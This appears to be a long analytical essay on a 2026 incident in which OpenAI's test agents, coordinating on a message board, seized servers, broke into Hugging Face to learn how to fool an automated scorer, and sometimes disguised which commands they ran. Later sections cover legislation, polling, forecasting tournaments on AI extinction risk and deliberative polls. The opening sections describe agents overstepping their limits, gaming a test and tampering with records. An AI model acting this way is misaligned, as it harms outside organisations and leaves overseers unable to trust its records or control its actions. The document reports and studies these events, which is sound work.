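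OpenAI's technical report, the source for this history, also shows that the company had several chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet use around 26 May. On 27 June an alarm led staff to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' traffic brought the server down, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company tightened its restrictions and let the tests resume on 7 July.

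Agents then found login details that people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take over some of its servers and copy private code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, knowing only that an AI agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

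At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's, had carried out intrusions, breaking into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

### What the investigators found

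OpenAI published its report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research released their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

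The test asked each agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some tasks were impossible, again by accident, because nobody could exploit the flaw. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the right string for any task. But they had read the published paper about the test and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. They attacked a real company largely to learn how to get past this check, which OpenAI had never built, as far as Wijk and colleagues know.

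Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' most common reason for the attack was to learn about the scorer, though some did want solutions. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters because developers rely on automatic checks to learn how their models behave. Hundreds of agents studying how to fool the scorer could corrupt many more test results than the one corrupted when an agent steals an answer.

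Some agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it was running one command while it ran another. Every example the investigators found was a small trial that was easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but people would have read the same transcripts.

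The investigation had serious limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues list themselves. They had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI agreed the questions with them in advance, and these excluded the quality of its safeguards and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The company could redact unpublished information, though the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not have time to read more than a thousand enormous transcripts themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes.

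The investigators also admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI's terms and asked for investigators with the powers of the US board that examines plane crashes, which does not need an airline's invitation.

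### Which arguments the attack supports

Melanie Mitchell suggested in Toronto in 2023 that a very intelligent machine would know what people wanted. The intrusion transcripts show that knowing may not be enough, because agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task and still joined in. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious.

The attack also supports the older argument that a system pursuing a goal may take harmful steps towards it. Nobody had told the agents to collect passwords or seize servers, but both were useful for passing a test. The argument does not assume malice, so it is consistent with what Hugging Face said after the attack. Its chief executive strongly believed there had been no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and one of his staff said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

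It is less clear whether the intrusions support Yann LeCun's prediction in Toronto that engineers would make advanced systems safe by improving them step by step. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but it then shut down the model and rebuilt its defences, as LeCun would expect. His prediction fails only if some future mistake is too large to correct, and a break-in that OpenAI contained within weeks can't show whether that will happen.

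The attack provides no evidence about whether a novice could make a virus with a chatbot's help, and very little about the probability of extinction. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed by November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Lost control, poor security or a bad test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while people hand over more and more of the work.

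Cotra had expected a few separate escapes, so the evidence changed her mind. But no scale exists for measuring how close a takeover is, and two points six months apart are weak evidence of a trend. The transcripts she studied support her on coordination and ambition, but they give less support to the idea of a patient, hidden operation, since these agents made little effort to hide from people.

The best evidence for her scenario comes from OpenAI's report instead. On 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. A different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. That is much closer to a lasting foothold. The investigators' remit did not cover it, so the public has only the company's account.

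Others saw the intrusions as a failure of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not simply run the test on an isolated machine. Isolation would have prevented this attack, but it would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do, and a company can't isolate an agent that its customers want to work on the internet.

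OpenAI blames "an outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. It also says that its products have protections that were off during the test. When it later ran the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, it found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring if it holds up, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it. A hundredfold fall, applied crudely to July, would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers.

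The attack was more of an outlier in its size than in the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI's own history, agents given impossible tasks in May reacted in much the same way. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced these models, and that training had rewarded it in at least one case. Similar incidents at Anthropic make it less likely that the fault is unique to OpenAI.

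Poor security and loss of control are therefore compatible explanations, and the reports support both. Weak barriers and ignored alarms explain how the agents got out, and the way OpenAI trained them helps explain why they tried. The reports support Cotra's timetable much less, and they count against the claim that better security would solve the whole problem.

### When an incident becomes a story

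The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who described the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to that. His own main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. But someone who already has that film in mind will find it easy to fit a swarm of escaped agents into the same story.

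The agents' own words make the story more gripping. When one discovered the message board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! We've found other agents!" Some volunteered to fail their tasks so that the rest could learn about the scorer, and both the agents and the investigators called this a sacrifice. The quotations are genuine, but what the agents did is stronger evidence than how they talked about it. Language models learn from human writing, so a model may sound like an excited conspirator whether or not it feels anything like excitement.

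An account of the attack also needs two measures of how common the behaviour was, because either one alone is misleading. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, which makes the behaviour look unusual. But at the height of the attack, the vast majority of the agents active on the message board were taking part, so an agent that found the board was quite likely to join in.

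Independent investigators helped by counting and by correcting the motive given in early accounts. The companies also revised their accounts. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach records edits that softened the claim about stolen answers, and argues that a dated correction is a sign of honest reporting. He is right, but most people will have heard only the first version. METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and have outsiders investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. People could also use such a log to judge how typical the July attack was.

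### What companies and politicians did

OpenAI shut down the test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. It paused training more widely in August and again in September. A company gives something up when it pauses training, as a person does by resigning, which suggests that the concern is real. But a pause doesn't show whether managers feared the models themselves or the lawsuits and publicity.

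In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. It had already argued in 2024 that Congress, rather than California, should regulate the most powerful models, so this was a smaller change of position than it might seem. A senator opened an inquiry into the attack the same month. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was also investigating AI companies, but its inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it can't have been a response.

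President Trump did not change his position. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. A break-in does not refute these claims about the harm regulation could do, but it does bear on his preference for "self-policing", because OpenAI went a week without noticing that its agents had attacked another company. In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that relies on internal and external auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors.

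Congress had not agreed on a frontier safety law by 4 December. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Several stronger proposals followed.

| Proposal | Who would check models | Power to stop a model | State laws |
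|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft, two Democrats and a Republican) | government evaluators working inside companies | the Commerce Secretary could block release | stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat) | independent organisations | no release without approval | stronger ones survive |
| FRONTIER Act (revised, Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat) | independent organisations | the government could block dangerous models | stronger ones survive |
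| Anthropic's draft bill | registered outside evaluators | a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | overrides some |

A rule that applied only at release would have missed the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The SAFE AI Act comes closer by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally, but the attack happened during a test. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face. Finally, it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. The case for such a limit rests on forecasts like Cotra's, and the attack does much less to support it.

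It is hard to say how far the attack moved legislators. Anthropic published the framework behind its bill in June, before the attack. At least one Republican, Representative Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill on frontier AI that same month, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bills of early December came after elections that will give Democrats both houses in January, and during a week of angry hearings about Nvidia, whose advanced chips may have reached China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed that he could not be trusted and that Congress must pass laws. The scandal added to the urgency about AI in general. It may be a good reason to doubt that executives will police themselves, but it is not evidence about whether agents will escape from tests.

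### Did public opinion change?

A good test would be to ask the public the same question in early July and again in August, but no published poll seems to have done this. The closest polling series provide only partial evidence.

| Pollster and question | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 52% (22–28 June 2026) | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | no reading above 39% (from March) | 36% (August), 39% (September) |
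| YouGov, liberals: concerned that AI could end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov, conservatives: the same question | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| AP-NORC: AI is developing too fast | – | 64% (24–28 September) |

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos figures. The September poll questioned 1,277 people, which gives a margin of error of about 2.7 points, assuming a simple random sample. If the August poll was the same size, a change between the two would need to be almost 4 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the reported rise was 3. Both polls came after OpenAI's announcement, so the rise can't measure the announcement's effect.

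Pew finished its interviews two weeks before the attack, so the 52% shows how worried Americans already were. The result is easy to misread because Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported it on 19 August, when the attack was well known. The share was 37% in 2021. Pew surveyed 3,488 people, which gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points on the same assumption.

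YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the largest change, a 19-point rise in liberals' concern over three years. If YouGov asked 300 liberals each time, chance could explain a shift of about 8 points. The attack may not be the only cause of the rise, because those three years also brought much better models and many warnings. Conservatives' concern was about the same after the attack as in 2023, although the same news was available to them. They may have discounted it because Trump opposes slowing AI down, or liberals may have become more worried because he does. The two groups may also have judged the facts differently because they hold different beliefs about government and China.

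By September, people's attention was divided among the attack, Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and company heads' calls for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of those calls. Even perfectly matched polls in June and September could not have separated the effect of the attack from that of the resignation, the estimate and the calls.

In an autumn poll of 2,140 American adults, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said AI was developing too fast. The poll's overall margin of error was 2.9 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also based on an autumn poll, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its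 own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop it altogether.

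## Structured deliberation among forecasters and among citizens

People who answered polls about AI in autumn 2026 had usually seen some news and had no chance to question anyone about it. Deliberation gives people time to study a question and argue with those who disagree before giving their view. Forecasters have spent months deliberating about extinction from AI, and randomly chosen citizens have deliberated about other questions concerning AI.

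### A tournament on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the tournament's purpose in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that policy debates assumed existential risks were large enough to matter, but people seldom said how large they thought they were. Many relied on the personal estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord.

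The tournament had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate, and the rest were superforecasters, who had built their records by forecasting events such as foreign elections, usually no more than two years ahead. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped.

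Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons.

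The institute offered bonuses for accurate forecasts on questions that would be resolved by 2024 or 2030, and cash prizes to people whose teammates found their comments most useful. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about extinction, so for distant questions it rewarded participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method with 1,500 members of the public on questions whose answers soon became known. People who had to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such reward. Nobody can yet check whether this holds for predictions about 2100.

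The organisers spent about six months writing precise definitions. "Extinction" meant a human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median estimates for AI at the end of the tournament:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
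| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100, made without past data to work from, was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups gave nearly the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where past data offer some guidance. This agreement suggests that the experts were not simply gloomier or worse at handling small probabilities.

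### Four months of argument

The groups' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 got closer during the tournament. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, and from twelvefold to eightfold in relative terms. The superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts' position, so if either group persuaded the other, the superforecasters persuaded the experts.

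Even that is uncertain. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the change might reflect news about AI safety during those months, and that he wouldn't put much weight on its statistical significance. Fewer than 30 AI experts gave a final answer on extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could fall without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much.

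Some of the exchanges suggest what went wrong. When an expert relied on Ord's estimate, a superforecaster answered that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion got no further. The superforecaster was right to reject the appeal to authority, but the two of them could have discussed the arguments in Ord's book. In other conversations, participants revised a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

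In an account quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, blamed the format. The organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over many of the 59 questions. McCluskey's main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He recommended the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the other person came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this person had several similar doubts that they never got round to discussing.

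He also said he had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The "experts" were people with relevant publications or work experience who were willing to give up months of their time. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were self-selected too. Three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Neither median therefore represents a whole profession.

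Although their estimates of extinction risk differed, both groups in the tournament expected advanced AI within decades, the experts by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster can think extinction from AI very unlikely and still believe that too few people are working to prevent it.

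### Who was more accurate?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

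The forecasters did much worse on AI than on most other subjects. For four questions, the institute compared the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved. Three questions were about the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts), and the fourth was about the mathematical Olympiad.

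| What happened | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised, but they too gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. However, both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They predicted that machines would capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

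Participants who had been more accurate did not rate the long-term risks consistently higher or lower, and the correlations were all close to zero. The scores therefore don't support the conclusion that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction.

A forecaster can underestimate the speed of AI progress and still have good reasons to think people will control AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Faster progress would therefore worry the superforecasters more, but their estimate would remain well below the experts'.

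The tournament also rewarded participants for guessing one another's answers, and the best guessers gave lower estimates of the risk. The superforecasters' advantage at guessing came from predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them had talked to for years. The result could mean that people with good judgement are less alarmed, but familiarity with a small community would explain the superforecasters' advantage just as well.

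For a legislator, the most practical result may be that a group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. That is a reason to prefer a survey or a tournament to one insider's number, but it doesn't settle which group's median to use. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' medians, since both groups may be wrong in the same direction. He suggests trying each figure in turn. If a policy looks sensible at both 0.38% and 3%, it need not wait for the dispute over the number to be resolved.

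### Twenty-two people and one disagreement

The tournament had spread its participants over many subjects. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people to find out whether closer engagement would help. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents look for evidence that would settle their dispute. The institute published the results in 2024.

The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The institute found the 11 experts in the concerned group through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31.

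| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

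According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants did not attribute the changes they made to the arguments. The small shifts in the medians may therefore have had other causes.

Participants could describe their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everybody. Some sceptics thought an AI would need great physical as well as mental abilities to do so.

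The two groups gave similar answers about the next 1,000 years, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%, but this question differed from the shorter-term one in more than its date. It asked about "severe harm", which included extinction, a fall of half or more in the population, and very low well-being. A sceptic could therefore have given 30% while still thinking extinction unlikely. The agreement is still real, and it matters for policy. These sceptics did not believe that AI was bound to turn out well, and many called their own estimates worryingly high. They thought humanity had centuries to prepare, while the concerned group thought it had a couple of decades.

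### Looking for evidence that would settle it

Much of the work went into finding "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

The sceptics gave this finding a 1% chance of happening and said it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, their estimate should fall only slightly without it, to about 0.09%, because 1% of 1% plus 99% of 0.09% is about 0.1%. So a single finding could greatly change their view, but they expected to learn almost nothing by waiting for it. The concerned group thought the finding more likely and would be reassured if years passed without it.

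The attack on Hugging Face has since come close to satisfying part of this crux, because OpenAI's agents seized servers without being told to. But METR was investigating why they did it, not whether a model could copy itself and survive a determined attempt to shut it down, and OpenAI stopped the model.

Even a very good crux would have closed only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Popular subjects of debate, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, would have closed less. The two groups also tended to want different evidence, so a finding that impressed one would often not sway the other. The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems visibly seeking power, while the concerned group wanted to know how alignment research was going.

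For these calculations, participants judged each crux separately, although several could come true together and have a larger combined effect. They also had to predict how they would react to news they had not yet heard, and Karger knows of no good data on whether people can do that.

### Why so few people changed their minds

One explanation is that the groups began with different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Each group would therefore demand a great deal of evidence for the outcome it found surprising, which was a sudden catastrophe for the sceptics and a safe outcome for the concerned group.

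Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, a worried expert puts it at 25%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The sceptic should rise to about 1% and the expert to about 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76. The sceptic would need three independent pieces of evidence this strong to reach 50%. Failure to converge therefore does not prove stubbornness, especially when so little evidence is available.

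Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, put more weight on participants' attachment to their positions. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they were safe from the embarrassment of being proved wrong. They point out that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

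The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because someone who honestly expects AI to look ordinary until it becomes dangerous would make the same forecasts. The second is better evidence, because it suggests that worried participants were used to being around people who shared their worry. The superforecasters' skill at predicting one another suggests that they, too, were used to being around people who agreed with them. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since a well-informed peer is a useful source, but it also means that members of each group were partly waiting for their peers to change their minds first.

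A commenter on the institute's summary argued that people who work on AI safety had more reason to be biased than superforecasters did. They would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by going from 0.1% to 2%. Superforecasters do have a reputation for resisting hype, but the commenter has a point that they had less at stake. Another reader had suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a longer argument than someone who doesn't. The commenter replied that this was probably true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to convince 11 careful people was a strong sign that this one was wrong too. Both are right, so a legislator should examine the weakest step in such an argument instead of counting the steps.

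The different starting assumptions and the lack of decisive evidence are enough to explain most of the gap. Forecasters' attachment to their own views probably explains why it hardly narrowed. People who discover that equally careful people disagree with them have some reason to move towards the other view, even if they can't find a flaw in their own, but few forecasters did. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a first-hand account of this difficulty. Its author had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and found the tournament hard to dismiss, but could bring himself to lower his estimate only to 20–25%.

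### What happens when the public gives a number

The institute also put its questions to several hundred members of the public recruited through an online survey platform. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'.

The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them the known probabilities of eight or ten events, including very rare ones, but gave them no new information about AI. The median estimate fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before.

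People often use small percentages to mean "unlikely", without distinguishing 2% from one in a million. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. But the lower figure in the survey is not necessarily better. When the researchers removed the smallest probability from the list, several people chose the smallest one that remained, perhaps because they wanted to give the lowest answer available.

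Karger had not repeated this test with experts or superforecasters by the time of his interview. The effect would probably be smaller for them, because they are more used to probabilities and many had settled views, but it could still be large enough to matter. The result is also a reason for caution when asking citizens for a probability, however long they have studied the subject.

### How a deliberative poll works

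James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. He designed it to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a good opportunity to consider it.

The organisers ask a random sample of the population for their opinions, then invite some of them to deliberate, usually for a weekend. They usually pay the participants, which helps to attract people who would not come out of interest alone. The participants receive a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with members from the opposing sides checks the briefing first.

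Participants discuss the briefing in groups of about a dozen and agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. After questioning the panel, they return to their groups. A moderator keeps order and encourages quieter members to speak, without giving an opinion. The Stanford lab also has an online platform that automates some of the moderation, for example by limiting how long each person can speak. Participants don't have to reach a consensus, and at the end each person fills in the original questionnaire again in private.

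A control group answers both questionnaires without deliberating. Suppose support for a safety law rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group. The news or the repeated questions could account for five points of the participants' rise, which leaves seven for the deliberation. The audiences in Toronto and at Harvard had no control group.

Each of these steps weakens a particular cue. Random selection prevents a campaign from filling the room with its supporters. The briefing presents each side's case, so participants depend less on famous names. A confident expert must answer questions in front of a rival who knows the subject equally well. The private questionnaire lets people keep an unpopular opinion. In the psychologists' terms, the weekend gives people the motivation and the ability to think a message through.

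Deliberation doesn't remove the cues, because participants still learn who the experts are and notice who speaks well. The experiments with AI persuaders showed that large numbers of facts persuade people even when many are false, and participants can't check more than a few in a weekend. Random selection is also imperfect, because people can decline the invitation. The organisers can compare those who accept with those who refuse on age, education and opinions, but two people with the same answers may still differ in how open they are to argument.

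### What citizens have deliberated about

The Stanford lab's first large forum on AI took place in October 2023, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group. Meta paid for it. The participants considered how chatbots should behave, including whether chatbots should be allowed to seem human. Afterwards, majorities of the participants from each country accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. The result did not bind Meta or any government. Technology companies also helped sponsor the lab's later forums on AI agents.

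Governments have used a related method, the citizens' panel, in which a smaller group writes recommendations together. Belgium convened one on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over several weekends. Such a panel can produce more detailed proposals than a questionnaire can, but 60 people are too few to estimate public opinion precisely, and writing a joint text pressures dissenters to go along with it.

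None of these exercises tested whether deliberation changes people's judgement of catastrophic AI risk. They show that ordinary citizens can discuss a technical subject and reach conditional conclusions, such as accepting a product if it carries a label. People have used chatbots and can imagine the consequences of a label, but neither they nor the experts who would advise them have similar experience of losing control of an AI system.

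### Can the organisers steer the result?

A common objection to citizens' forums is that whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts decides the outcome. Meta's role makes this a reasonable worry. A company that pays for a forum about chatbots can choose questions that assume people will have chatbots, and even balanced answers will not correct that assumption.

An advisory committee drawn from opposing sides is a partial safeguard, because each side can object to slanted wording. It works best when everyone agrees on what the sides are. On AI risk, one committee might pit an expert who fears extinction against one who dismisses it, while another might pit both against a specialist in discrimination. Each committee would be balanced by its own definition of the sides, but citizens who heard the first would probably leave thinking more about extinction.

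The briefing would have a similar problem with numbers. It could truthfully say that AI researchers gave a median of 10%, that the tournament's experts said 3%, or that superforecasters said 0.38%. Even if it printed all three, it could still influence readers by adding the odds of a lightning strike. The institute's public survey suggests that this choice could affect readers more than any argument in the text.

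Organisers could measure such effects by writing two briefings, one approved by people who fear catastrophe and one by people who don't, and assigning them at random to different discussion groups. They could assign the experts at random in the same way. If both versions led to similar conclusions, the charge of steering would be much weaker, and any difference would help readers judge how far to trust the result. This would need a larger sample and more money, since each comparison would use only part of the sample.

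It would also help to ask citizens about precautions instead of probabilities. No evidence suggests that a weekend's discussion would let citizens estimate the chance of extinction better than the forecasters, who failed to agree after months. But whether a 1% chance of disaster justifies delaying a useful product is partly a question of values, on which experts have no special authority. Karger suspects that people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might still agree on measures such as liability for developers, and the tournament's answers about money and researchers partly support this.

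Politicians may not use the results. Karger cites research on US intelligence agencies, which did not build crowd forecasts into their reports even though the forecasts were accurate, partly because officials wanted explanations and were unwilling to act on a number alone. A deliberative poll also produces percentages, but it leaves a record of citizens' questions and the experts' replies, which a legislator could use when questioning witnesses.
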